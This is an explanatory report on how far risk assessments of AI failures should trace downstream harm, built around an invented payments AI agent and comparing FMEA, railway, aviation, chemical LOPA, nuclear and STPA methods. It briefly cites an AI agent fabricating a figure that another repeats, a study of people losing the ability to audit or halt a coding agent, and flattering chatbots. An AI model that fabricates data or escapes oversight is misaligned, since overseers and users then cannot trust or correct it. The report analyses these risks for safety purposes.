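# Where risk assessments of AI failures should end: setting and testing the boundary for downstream effects

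## What it means for a risk assessment to end

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much damage would follow. Engineers have long assessed aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants this way, and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same for their own systems. Every assessment follows the effects of a failure only so far, and the point where it stops is called the terminal boundary. Most engineers instead use the terms "system boundary" or "external boundary", which have similar but not always identical meanings.

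In an invented example, a company that passes card payments from shoppers to merchants uses an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that can take actions as well as produce text) to approve changes to its server configuration. In stage 1, the agent approves a change it should have rejected, and payments stop. In stage 2, merchants who depend on the company lose sales. In stage 3, the trouble reaches people who may never have heard of the company: the merchants' suppliers, whose invoices go unpaid, and some public services that collect fees through the same platform. An analyst could end the assessment after any of these stages, and would write a rather different document in each case.

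### The vocabulary, applied to the payments chain

The chain begins with a failure, meaning a system's inability to perform a required function within stated limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes much the same definition from a software engineering standard. The agent fails when it approves the bad change, and the platform fails when it stops processing payments. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also counts it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification describes the system's function badly. An agent that obeyed every approval rule would still have failed if the rules left out a check that the job plainly needed.

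Everything the wrong approval causes, directly or through other systems and people, is a downstream effect. Propagation is the passing of those effects from one system, person or organisation to the next. Avižienis and colleagues describe how it works between computer systems. An error (a wrong internal state) in system A produces further errors until one reaches the interface through which A serves system B, making A's service incorrect. For B, A's failure is an external fault, and if B has a weakness that lets the fault in, B may then fail its own users. Many errors never reach the interface, because a duplicate component compensates for the faulty one or because nobody needs the corrupted data. But the mechanism has no last step. The merchant who can't take payments causes problems for the supplier, who causes problems for someone else.

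When several AI agents work together, it can be hard to tell propagation from mere copying. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks that arise between AI agents in companies, describes one agent fabricating a figure and a second repeating it word for word, including its hedges and attribution. *EAIR* classes this as a failure by the first agent, which the second only passes on. The handoff contributes to the failure when, for instance, a database records the figure as verified or an approval is based on it. By that standard, the payments agent makes its own contribution even if another agent invented the test results it relied on.

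A barrier is anything expected to stop or weaken effects as they spread. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) found no common terminology across industries and proposed a narrower definition, limited to physical or non-physical means planned for that purpose. An engineer who reviews the agent's approvals would qualify, as would a script that undoes a bad change. A merchant's cash drawer would not, because nobody installed it as a safeguard against card outages, yet it may save a good part of the day's sales. The wider definition is more useful for tracing effects, though an analyst who counts on the cash drawer should check how many merchants still have one.

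Hazard and harm are easy to confuse. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside the system. In its example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and on how near the city is, which the plant's engineers don't control. "Payments are not going through" is a hazard in the same sense. It may cost almost nothing early on a public holiday, but it costs a great deal on the busiest shopping day of the year. Harm is the injury, damage or loss that the assessment is meant to prevent. In the payments example, the harm is the lost sales and what follows from them.

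A failure may cause no harm if a barrier holds. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, that harm can also occur without any failure. Suppose the agent correctly approves a maintenance shutdown that falls on market day, and the merchants lose sales. An assessment that starts only from failures will miss this loss, however distant its terminal boundary.

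Srivastava writes the expected loss from a failure as a product of three factors, for a given system with its tools, permissions and safeguards in place:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

P(F) is the probability of the failure, P(H | F) is the probability that the failure leads to harm after the barriers have acted, and E[S | H, F] is the average severity of that harm if it occurs. Each factor needs its own evidence. The analyst must also choose the kind of harm before calculating anything, and that choice sets the terminal boundary for the calculation. If H means "merchants lose sales", then S measures only lost sales, and the formula can be correct for that harm while leaving out others, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

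The terminal boundary is the outer limit of what the analyst follows. It can differ from the system boundary, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the frontier between a system and its environment. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) separates the two in a study of truck drive trains. One analysis ran from faulty components to hazards such as an unintended start. Another ran from the hazard to its impact on people nearby, given a situation such as parking on a slope. The assessment therefore continued past the truck, where the system ended, to the injured pedestrian. Analysts can also draw several system boundaries within the terminal one. The method in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the approach of the *STPA Handbook* to AI, does not fix their number, and a hazard inside one boundary can lead to losses defined in another. The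 payments company might draw one boundary around the agent and its reviewers, and another around the platform.

### Why the chain has to stop somewhere

Chains of effects branch. One stoppage affects thousands of merchants, each with its own suppliers and staff, and a complete account would soon have to describe a large part of the local economy. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), written by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates the problem with a desk telephone. The system could extend to the wall socket, the line to the pole, the exchange or even the world's telephone network. The handbook sets the boundary according to the complaint. If the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the boundary can be close to the telephone, but if there is static on the line, it has to be much further out.

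Evidence also becomes scarcer further from the failure. The company's logs record the minute payments stopped, but not which shoppers walked out and which came back the next day. By stage 3, the unpaid invoice is only one of several causes of a supplier's cash shortage. With AI systems, evidence can become scarce closer to the failure. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little practical guidance on drawing boundaries for systems built from several vendors' parts, and no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each interface. They expect blind spots at those interfaces.

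Time also limits an assessment. Vesely and colleagues observe that deadlines force decisions before all the relevant information is available, so nobody can know all the consequences of a choice when making it. They also warn against misdirected effort, using the example of an imaginary Professor Jones who investigates one sub-area, follows a fascinating question into another, and drifts steadily away from the information needed for the decision. Similarly, an analyst who spends a month on the suppliers' suppliers may have neglected the rollback script.

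Investigators working backwards after an accident face the same problem, even though they have better evidence in hindsight. Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying an accident's causes depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis, because every cause has an earlier cause.

All of this explains why an analyst must stop tracing effects, but it gives no reason to think that the harm stops or even gets smaller.

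### What the terminal boundary is not

An assessment also has an inward limit, which is the lowest level of component detail it examines. Vesely and colleagues call this the "limit of resolution". It sets how detailed the analysis is, while the external boundary sets how comprehensive it is. In the telephone example, the limit of resolution determines whether the analysis goes down to the screws or to the molecules. A team could examine the payments agent down to individual lines of its instructions and still leave out every effect outside the company. The detail would make the assessment look thorough, and a reader can easily mistake it for broad coverage.

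Screening removes whole scenarios that seem too improbable to pursue. The terminal boundary leaves out only the later effects of a scenario that stays in the assessment. Those effects may be almost certain, because once payments have been down for a day, merchants will lose sales without any further unlikely event. The two can still interfere with each other when an analyst drops every scenario whose probability times severity falls below a cut-off. A boundary drawn close to the initial failure lowers the severity scores by leaving out the merchants' losses, so the analyst drops some scenarios that would have stayed in if those losses had been counted.

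Ziosi and colleagues treat deciding how far an assessment follows the consequences of a failure and deciding how much risk is acceptable as separate planning steps, and the figures they quote show why both need stating. In US aviation, failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The aviation figure applies to a condition of the aircraft and the nuclear figure to a death, which are different points in the chain from failure to harm, so a threshold means little unless the reader knows which event it limits.

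Legal liability has its own rules for who bears a loss. The company's contracts may cap what it owes merchants for an outage, but the merchants have still lost the sales. Srivastava records regulatory and legal consequences separately from the harm to those affected, which seems right. A lawsuit against the payments company would be another downstream effect, and the analyst can include it without using it to decide where the assessment ends.

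### How moving the boundary changes a decision

Suppose the payments company is considering whether to have an engineer check each of the agent's approvals. The check costs c per year and prevents, on average, q stoppages per year. Each stoppage does harm h₁ to the company and further harm h₂ to the merchants, with any compensation counted once only. An analyst who ends at stage 1 recommends the check if q × h₁ is greater than c. An analyst who ends at stage 2 recommends it if q × (h₁ + h₂) is greater than c. Whenever

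q × h₁ < c < q × (h₁ + h₂)

the two give opposite advice. They agree on the cost, on the number of stoppages and on the harm to the company, and all of those estimates may be perfect.

Outside that range, the choice of boundary doesn't affect this decision. For example, if the check already saves the company more than it costs, counting the merchants' losses as well doesn't change the decision. A wider boundary also doesn't always favour more caution. If the agent approves urgent repairs faster than people can, merchants gain from shorter outages, and an assessment that ends at stage 1 leaves out most of that benefit too. A comparison that follows harms to stage 2 but benefits only to stage 1 would be worse than one that follows both to the same stage, whether that is stage 1 or stage 2.

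Boundaries in time work the same way. Vesely and colleagues describe a man who trades in his car every two years. He needs a quite different maintenance policy than he would if he planned to run the car for as long as possible, even though the facts about the car are the same in both cases.

The same handbook accepts that analysts short of money, time or staff must sometimes move the external boundary inwards, provided they expect less information from the result. For example, someone worried about television reception might like to include the state of the ionosphere, but would do better to settle for finding the best angle for the roof antenna. Analysts can easily move the boundary inwards and forget to expect less. An assessment of the payments agent that ends at stage 1 can support the claim that the agent is unlikely to stop the platform, but not that it is safe to deploy, if "safe"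 is meant to cover the merchants.

### Explicit and implicit boundaries

A boundary is explicit when the assessors state where it lies and why. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analyse how people at a generic AI company whose staff use an AI coding agent could lose the ability to audit, reverse or halt the changes it makes. They set the system boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation, and concede that this appears to understate the stakes, since theft of the developer's intellectual property might mean uncontrolled spread of the technology for everyone else. They keep the boundary because they think mixing the organisational and societal levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on. That argument is about usefulness and does not settle how large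 the harm to society would be. Because they state it, a reader can disagree and ask for a second analysis at the level of society.

Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to draw different boundaries from the same sources. They regard this as normal for such methods, which aim to make the analyst's judgements open to audit. An auditor needs a written record, so the *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to document any losses the analysis explicitly excludes. One sentence would be enough for the payments company: "We followed the effects as far as merchants' lost sales, because we hold no data on their suppliers."

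A boundary is implicit when nobody chose it for the case at hand. It can come from a definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments for advanced AI, notes that some definitions leave out harms such as the psychological effects of a flattering chatbot to focus the analysis on specific hazards. That focus may be sensible, but an analyst who borrows the definition also leaves out those harms, perhaps without noticing. An assessment form can also set an implicit boundary. The template in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a row for risks, harms and mitigations, with a remark that "impact assessment" is more about second- and third-order effects. This division of work is reasonable if somebody carries out the impact assessment, but it becomes a terminal boundary if nobody does.

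At the payments company, an engineer might type "payments unavailable" in the risk form's "effect on service" box and move on to the next row. The company's monitoring covers only its own servers, last year's assessment ended at the same place, and the reviewer finds every box full. The assessment then leaves out the effects on merchants, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

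## Where established engineering methods stop

The "effect on service" box on the payments company's form comes from a long engineering tradition. For decades, engineers who build weapons, railways, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have followed written procedures that set, more or less explicitly, the last effect an analyst has to consider. An analysis of military equipment can stop at the machine itself, while a nuclear analysis can extend to cancers 50 miles away. Most procedures are written on the assumption that somebody else will continue the analysis from the endpoint, but only some specify who.

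### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes each part of a system, lists the ways it can fail, and records what each failure would do. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, set out a version for military equipment. It sorted equipment into "indenture levels", from the complete system down to individual parts.

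It asks for three effects of every failure. The local effect is the effect on the failed item itself, which can be the same as the failure, as when a pump stops. The next-level effect is the effect on the items one level up. The end effect is the total effect on the uppermost system, and the chain of effects stops there. The terminal boundary therefore depends on what the uppermost system is. The end effect of a dead transistor may be "no transmission" in an analysis of a radio, but it might be an abandoned mission in an analysis of the aircraft carrying that radio.

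The buyer mostly decides where the analysis stops. The contract names the equipment and can specify the level of analysis. The contractor has to write the name of the top item on every worksheet, so a reader can see where the effects end. The contractor must also list any items omitted from the analysis, with a reason for each, but the department does not ask for a list of omitted effects.

The results of one analysis can feed into another. When a replaceable module performs a function, the department wants a separate FMEA that treats the module as a system. The effects on the module's outputs then become its failure modes in the analysis of the larger system. In principle, analysts could continue beyond the aircraft to the squadron and the airbase, but somebody would have to commission an analysis of each larger item. The contractor must make sure that other teams on the programme, such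 as safety and maintenance, use the results, but this duty doesn't put anyone in charge of what happens outside the programme.

The method treats external interfaces mainly as sources of failure. The department defines an interface as an outside system that the analysed system needs in order to work properly, such as a supply of power, cooling or input signals. The contractor marks these on the block diagrams and analyses their failures alongside those of the system's own parts. The worksheet therefore covers a failure of the ship's power that shuts down the radar, but it has no column for a radar fault that trips the ship's power and shuts down other equipment, unless the ship is the top item.

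The severity column covers more than the end effect does. Category I covers failures that may cause death or the loss of the weapon system, Category II severe injury or major damage, Category III minor injury or damage with some loss of availability, and Category IV only unscheduled repairs. An analyst can therefore record an end effect that stops at the machine and a severity that depends on who was nearby, without explaining in the row how one leads to the other. When the effects at higher levels are unknown, the department lets the analyst rate severity by the effect at the level under analysis, so a mild rating may mean only that nobody has examined the higher levels.

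In the numerical version of the method, that hidden step gets a symbol. The score for one failure mode is

C = β × α × λ × t × 10⁶

where λ is the part's failure rate per hour, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time in hours, and β is the probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to the loss named in its severity category. (The factor of a million just keeps the numbers readable.) In the Department of Defense's own example, a part fails 7.2 times per million hours over a one-hour phase of a mission. Two of its failure modes belong in Category II, with α of 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.5 for both. They score 1.08 and 0.72, which makes 1.80 for the part.

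β does the same job as P(H | F) in Srivastava's formula for expected loss, and here it is the analyst's judgement. The department's guide is 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, and up to 0.1 for a possible one. Someone who thought the loss merely possible, and put β at 0.1, would score the same part at 0.36. That is a factor of five from a single opinion about what happens after the failure. The department does say to use the scores only for ranking.

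### One worksheet row

The table below fills in the main columns for the payments agent with invented entries. It uses only the layout of the 1980 procedure, which doesn't apply to software.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Configuration agent; approves or rejects changes to the payment servers |
| Failure mode and cause | Approves a change it should reject, because the test results were out of date |
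| Operating phase | Weekday trading hours |
| Local effect | Agent releases a faulty change |
| Next higher effect | Payment servers refuse valid cards |
| End effect | Platform stops processing payments |
| Detection | Alarm on the number of completed payments |
| Compensating provisions | Script that undoes the change; engineer on call |
| Severity | Category III, loss of availability |

The merchants do not appear in this row because the top item is the platform. If the company instead named "the platform and the merchants who use it" as the top item, the analyst would fill in the same form by the same rules, but the entries would change. "Platform stops processing payments" would move to the box for the next higher effect, and the end effect would become "merchants lose card sales".

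The severity entry also fits poorly, because an outage may not injure anyone or damage any equipment. If the department's four categories don't suit an item, the contractor may write new ones based on lost inputs or outputs, with the buyer's approval. For the payments company, "more than 1,000 merchants unable to take cards for an hour" would be a reasonable category.

### What the 2018 edition of IEC 60812 changed

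The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the international standard for FMEA, IEC 60812. The standard's second edition, *Analysis Techniques for System Reliability* (2006), stated the aim of finding all the unwanted effects "within the defined boundaries of the system being analysed". It defined a failure effect as a consequence for the operation, function or status of the item. Its definition of severity mentioned the item's surroundings and operator, but also referred to the defined boundaries.

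The third edition, the IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), is worded more broadly. Its introduction describes the method as evaluating effects on the performance of the item or process and on "the surrounding environment and personnel". It takes its terms from Electropedia, the IEC's vocabulary of electrical engineering, whose entry *failure effect* (2015) includes consequences both within and beyond the boundary of the failed item. The planning stage now has a step for identifying boundaries.

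The new wording is a limited change. The "failed item" may be a single valve, and an effect beyond the valve can still be well inside the plant. The IEC lists seven significant changes, including general wording for all applications, advice on tailoring the method and new ways of ranking failures, and none of them concerns how far to follow an effect. The new wording makes it harder to argue that effects on outsiders fall outside the method, but a team that wants to stop at the platform can still do so by drawing its boundary there.

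In the 2006 edition, the IEC also warned that FMEA is unsuitable for failures that depend on each other or follow in sequence, because it takes failures one at a time and treats them as independent. This limitation matters more as the boundary moves outwards, since the trouble an outage causes among merchants and their suppliers is likely to involve such failures. Moving the top item outwards gives the analyst a place to record the merchants' losses, but it won't do much to help work out how one loss leads to another.

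### Railways

European railways divide the work between two organisations. *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the EN 50126 standard from the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), shows this division as an hourglass. The upper half is risk assessment, which is mainly the job of the "railway duty holder", the body responsible for the railway. The duty holder identifies hazards, analyses their consequences and decides how to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The safety requirements and a list of the identified hazards then pass through the neck to the lower half, which is hazard control. In this half, the supplier of a train or signalling system looks for the causes of each hazard and shows that the design meets the requirements.

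The division works because both sides define a hazard at the same place, the boundary of the system. During the risk assessment, the duty holder treats the new system as a black box and looks only at what could go wrong at that boundary. CENELEC's example is a train that moves when it shouldn't. This is a single hazard at the boundary, but it can lead to a collision in one setting and to a passenger falling onto the track in another. The supplier can study the brakes and other reasons the train might move while the duty holder studies how crowded the platforms are, and neither needs the other's knowledge.

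Boundaries can also sit inside one another, so that a hazard at one level is a cause at the next. If a train's braking distance is too long, that is a hazard for the train and one cause of a larger hazard for the railway, that the train passes a red signal into another train's path. The resulting accident would be a collision. A barrier outside the train, such as signalling equipment that orders an emergency brake, may prevent the collision, but a supplier who took credit for it would be relying on someone else's equipment.

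The great advantage over the military worksheet is that someone is responsible for effects beyond the supplier's boundary. CENELEC tells each project to assign responsibilities unambiguously, to avoid gaps and overlaps. If the duty holder provides no risk assessment, a supplier may do it under contract, but only if it has documented competence to consider the whole operation. The duty holder should still accept the results. When the supplier finds a new hazard, or can't meet the requirements without a new operating rule or a safeguard outside the system, the supplier and the duty holder have to revise the risk assessment.

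Both sides can still miss things. The "technical system" in the lower half excludes its operators and their actions, and the designer may assume that the risk assessment has already dealt with human factors. If it hasn't, both sides could overlook a driver's likely confusion over a new display. In CENELEC's diagram, the duty holder's analysis also has its own terminal boundary at accidents, so the railway's separate work on availability would have to cover a week of cancelled trains after a harmless derailment, if anything does.

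### Aircraft

In a functional hazard assessment, aircraft engineers start from what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on a runway or show the pilots their height, and ask what would happen if it did these things wrongly or not at all. The engineering society SAE International describes this procedure, which supports compliance with section 25.1309 of the US and European rules for large aeroplanes, in ARP4761A. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises analysts to look for dangerous conditions by considering failures at the level of the whole aeroplane, its systems and its equipment.

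The analyst then places each condition in one of five severity classes. Bentley (2024), writing for an aviation training company, describes the lowest two in the European scheme. A condition with no safety effect doesn't change the aircraft's operational capability or the crew's workload. A minor condition doesn't significantly reduce safety, and the crew can easily handle the actions it requires. Major conditions, the next class up, significantly reduce the safety margin or cause some discomfort or injury. Hazardous conditions may kill or seriously injure a few people on board, or demand more than the crew can reliably do. Catastrophic conditions typically cause many deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

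A failure's severity class depends on the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew can do about it, as well as on which part broke. Losing the wheel brakes at the gate is a nuisance, but losing them just after touching down on a short, wet runway could destroy the aircraft. The more severe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, the less probable the failure condition must be.

It is unclear how far this classification covers people outside the aircraft. The definition of a failure condition from Sofema Aviation Services (2023), the same training company, includes effects on the aeroplane, its occupants "and/or other persons", but the classes mostly describe what happens on board. This makes little difference for a crash that kills everyone on the aircraft, because the condition is already in the top class and counting the people under the flight path can't raise it. It matters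 more for a failure that hurts only people outside the aircraft. If a panel came off over a town, the crew might hardly be affected, and the analyst would have to rely on the phrase "other persons" to give the failure a serious class.

The scale leaves out disruption altogether, so a fault that grounds a whole fleet can be classed as having no safety effect, although thousands of passengers miss their flights. The military procedure, by contrast, counts loss of availability in its third category. Regulators define the aircraft classes, the manufacturer applies them, and the regulator must accept the result. Other bodies have their own duties to deal with effects beyond the aircraft. Airlines deal with stranded passengers, and British planning policy restricts building near the ends of busy runways because of the risk to people on the ground. Unlike a railway's supplier, which passes hazards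 on to the railway, the aircraft manufacturer doesn't give these bodies a list of leftover effects.

### Chemical plants

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a quick way to check whether a chemical plant has enough safeguards against one particular accident. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set it out in the 2001 book *Layer of Protection Analysis*. The analyst pairs a single cause with a single consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

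Take an invented tank of flammable solvent whose level controller fails once in ten years, so that the tank starts to overfill. An operator responding to an alarm misses the problem one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of a spill is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The sum is valid only if the safeguards really are independent. If the alarm takes its signal from the same broken controller, it deserves no credit at all.

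At this point the analyst can stop or go on. The 2001 book offers several ways of rating the consequence, and one of them does not refer directly to harm to people or involve estimating injuries. It grades a release by how much material escapes and how dangerous the material is, for example whether it is toxic or flammable and whether it is above its boiling point. A large release of dangerous material gets a high category, and the category determines how rare the event must be.

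The other variants go on to estimate harm to people. Suppose the spilled solvent catches fire with probability 0.3, someone is nearby with probability 0.2, and that person dies with probability 0.5. Multiplying the three gives 0.03, and multiplying that by the spill frequency of 0.0001 per year gives 0.000003, or about three deaths in a million years. Both frequencies describe the same tank with the same safeguards. Judging one against a target meant for the other would make the plant look about 33 times worse or better than it is.

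A release-based target reflects a judgment about how releases affect people. Whoever wrote the company's risk criteria made that judgment in advance, for plants in general, and the analyst assessing a particular tank doesn't revisit it. Identical spills beside an empty field and beside a school get the same category unless the company has adjusted its criteria for the site.

The company fixes this endpoint when it chooses a variant and a set of criteria. If the case is too complicated or too serious for LOPA, the usual next step is a full quantitative risk assessment, which models the fire or the toxic cloud. Public rules cover some of the effects beyond the fence. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency requires plants that hold large amounts of listed chemicals to estimate how far a worst-case release could reach at a harmful level and how many people live within that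 distance. This calculation includes the school, but it is separate from LOPA, and LOPA does not require anyone to connect the two.

### Nuclear plants

Probabilistic assessments of nuclear plants have three numbered levels, each with its own stopping point. Level 1 starts from events such as a burst pipe or a loss of power and ends with the frequency of damage to the reactor core. Level 2 starts from the damaged core, covers whether the containment building holds, and ends with the amount, timing and likelihood of radioactive releases. Level 3 covers how the weather spreads the release and how it affects the surrounding population, and ends with deaths, later cancers, contaminated land and cost.

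Each level takes its input from the one before. Level 1 analysts group accident sequences by the condition they leave the plant in, and Level 2 analysts start from those groups. Level 2 ends with a set of typical releases, which Level 3 analysts need to begin. If an assessment stops after Level 1 or Level 2, somebody else can therefore continue from its results later.

Nuclear risk assessments often stop before Level 3, the analysis of offsite consequences. Every operating American plant has a Level 1 assessment, usually with a shortened Level 2 that estimates only the frequency of large early releases, which could kill people before they have time to leave. Full Level 3 studies are much rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published one covering five plants in 1990 and didn't begin another on that scale until 2011. Plants applying to extend their licences do make simpler offsite calculations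 to see which safety improvements are worth the money. Practice varies between countries, and the Netherlands routinely expects Level 3.

American regulators use substitute measures instead of routine Level 3 studies. The commission's safety goals concern deaths among people living nearby, but for everyday decisions it checks whether core damage is rarer than about once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release rarer than about once in 100,000. The commission drew on earlier offsite studies to argue that a plant meeting these figures would also meet the goals. This resembles the chemical company's release categories, but the regulator has publicly done the missing calculation, from release to offsite harm, for several real plants. The argument may not hold as well for a new kind of reactor or a site with far more neighbours.

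Even Level 3 has a limit, which is defined by distance. The commission's goal for early deaths applies within one mile of the site boundary, and its goal for cancer deaths within ten miles. When the commission weighs the costs and benefits of a safety measure, it normally counts radiation doses out to 50 miles. The 1990 study reported doses both within 50 miles and out to 1,000 miles.

A longer cut-off distance can make a plant look worse or better, depending on whether the analyst measures total deaths or average risk per person. For example, an accident might cause two cancer deaths among the 10,000 people within ten miles and 20, including those two, among the million people within 50 miles. Moving the cut-off from ten miles to 50 raises the total tenfold but lowers the average risk from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000, because most of the added people live far from the plant. Somebody who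 wanted a reassuring figure could use a short distance for the total and a long one for the average. A cut-off is therefore hard to judge without knowing which measure it applies to.

State and local authorities must plan for the effects of a release beyond the plant fence, whether or not anyone has completed a Level 3 study of the plant. American emergency plans cover direct exposure within roughly ten miles of a large plant and contaminated food and water within roughly 50 miles.

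### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Most of the methods so far start with something going wrong and trace its effects outwards. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook*, starts with the losses to be avoided. Stakeholders name the losses they can't accept before any analysis, and the analyst works back from these to the states and actions that could cause them.

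Leveson and Thomas suggest identifying the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. Their examples include death and injury, environmental damage, a failed mission, leaked information and loss of customer satisfaction. The list may come from managers, customers or government regulations. It can include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, even one that depends on things the designers don't control. These losses form the terminal boundary, which can therefore lie far downstream of the machine.

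Analysts set the system boundary separately, and much more narrowly. Leveson and Thomas think it is most useful to include the parts that the designers have some control over. Each hazard must be traceable to at least one loss. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, models who and what controls the system, and looks for control actions that could break the constraint.

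For the payments company, the loss might be "merchants lose sales" and the hazard "the platform does not complete valid payments". The first constraint is that the platform must complete valid payments. A second can require the company to detect a stoppage and limit the merchants' losses. This second constraint might lead the company to send a warning message telling shops to ask for cash, which an engineer filling in the FMEA row above would have had little reason to think of.

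Because STPA doesn't start from broken parts, it can also identify harm that occurs when nothing has failed, such as harm from the maintenance shutdown on market day. Leveson and Thomas mention a ferry service that stopped because anti-theft devices in rental cars disabled the cars when the ferries moved.

STPA doesn't follow the effects from the hazard to the loss. Analysts assume the worst about outside conditions so they don't have to predict them, but this doesn't show how large the loss would be or how often it would happen. An outage that costs merchants a hundred dollars and one that bankrupts a dozen of them can trace back to the same hazard. Stakeholders can rank the losses by importance, which helps set priorities but doesn't measure the amounts. The method also depends heavily on who helps list the losses. If nobody represents the merchants' suppliers, their losses are missing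 from the list, and working backwards from it won't find them.

### The six methods compared

The table gives the usual practice for each method. A particular project may well go further.

| Method | Last effect assessed | Who fixes that point | Who takes over beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA (MIL-STD-1629A) | End effect on the top item, with a severity rating that can include injury and damage | The buyer, through the contract | Nobody outside the programme; its safety and maintenance teams use the results |
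| Railways (EN 50126-2) | For the supplier, a hazard at the system boundary; for the duty holder, accidents | The system definition agreed for the project | The duty holder, for everything past the supplier's boundary |
| Aircraft functional hazard assessment | Effects on the aircraft, crew and occupants, with limited attention to other people | Regulators, through the severity classes | Airlines, airports and planning authorities, under their own duties |
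| Chemical LOPA | A release of a given size and type, or deaths and injuries in other variants | The company, through its risk criteria | Analysts doing a full quantitative assessment, and emergency planners |
| Nuclear Levels 1 to 3 | Core damage, then release, then offsite harm out to a set distance | Mainly the regulator | The next level's analysts, if anyone commissions them, and public authorities for emergencies |
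| STPA | Losses that stakeholders name, without estimates of their size | Stakeholders for the losses, analysts for the system boundary | Nobody by default; constraints can require a response after a hazard occurs |

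## The reasons given for stopping, and how to test them

People who end an assessment at the edge of a platform, an aircraft or a 50-mile circle usually have a reason, though they don't always write it down. The reason tends to be one of six: they can't control what happens further on, someone else is responsible for it, a barrier will stop the effects, the effects will fade with distance, nobody can estimate the later effects well enough to inform the decision, or following them would take more effort than it is worth. Any of these can be true, and asking one well-chosen question is often enough to tell whether it is true in a given case.

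A good reason for doing nothing to prevent or reduce an effect may not justify omitting it from the assessment, since readers then can't tell it exists. The payments company might reasonably do nothing about its merchants' suppliers and still write a sentence saying that long outages leave those suppliers unpaid.

### Stop rules in accident investigation

In Rasmussen's account, investigators working back from an accident tend to stop at a cause that is familiar enough to seem like an explanation, or at one they already know how to fix. After an outage at the payments company, they might stop at "the agent approved a bad change", because adding a human reviewer is an obvious fix, and never ask why the test results were out of date.

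In *The ETTO Principle*, a book about how people trade thoroughness for efficiency, Hollnagel lists some less respectable stop rules. Investigators may stop because they have reached the bottom of a list of categories, they have run out of time or money, the explanation suits the institution, or continuing would lead to uncomfortable conclusions. The book's opening chapter, *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, quotes Nietzsche on the relief people feel when they can explain something unknown in familiar terms.

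Hollnagel thinks every analysis needs a stop rule, and much of this seems to apply to effects as well as causes. The last box on a risk form can end a search for effects, just as the last item in a list of categories can end a search for causes. An engineer may also stop at "platform down" because it is familiar and there is a script to fix it, whereas a supplier's cash shortage is unfamiliar and has no obvious cure.

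Stopping at a curable point is easier to defend when tracing causes than when tracing effects, though. If the outage could not have happened without the bad approval, preventing such approvals prevents that kind of outage, whatever caused them. But an analyst who traces effects and stops at "platform down, script restores it" has not prevented any of the later effects. Merchants lose sales until the script works, and the size of their losses determines how quickly it needs to work.

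### Lack of control

An assessment should help someone make a decision. If nothing the assessor can decide would change an effect, studying it takes time away from effects that a decision could change.

Assessors can influence many effects that they don't control. The payments company doesn't control a supplier's bank balance, but it decides whether the agent may approve changes on the busiest shopping day of the year, and that decision affects how many suppliers go unpaid.

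A reviewer should ask whether anything the assessor could still change, including the decision to go ahead, would make the effect smaller or rarer. If so, the assessor has confused control over the effect with control over its cause.

### Someone else's responsibility

Dividing the work between organisations can produce a better assessment than one could manage alone, as it does for train suppliers and railways. If both analysed everything, they would waste effort and might well contradict each other.

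This division of responsibility fails if the other party doesn't know about it. Merchants are responsible for their own cash flow, but few will know that an AI agent approves changes to the payment servers, or how long an outage might last. A merchant could reasonably plan for ten minutes without card payments and still be unprepared for a two-day outage.

Responsibility can also be narrower than it sounds. A regulator may supervise the payments company's finances but have no duty to look at its software. The reviewer can ask exactly who is responsible and whether they have agreed to be. A good answer is a named organisation that has received the relevant information and accepted the job, not just "the merchants" or "the regulator".

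### A barrier that will hold

Chemical engineers often have good evidence for their barriers. If a company tests its shut-off valves every year and knows how often they stick, an analyst can show that a spill is too rare to justify modelling the fire that might follow.

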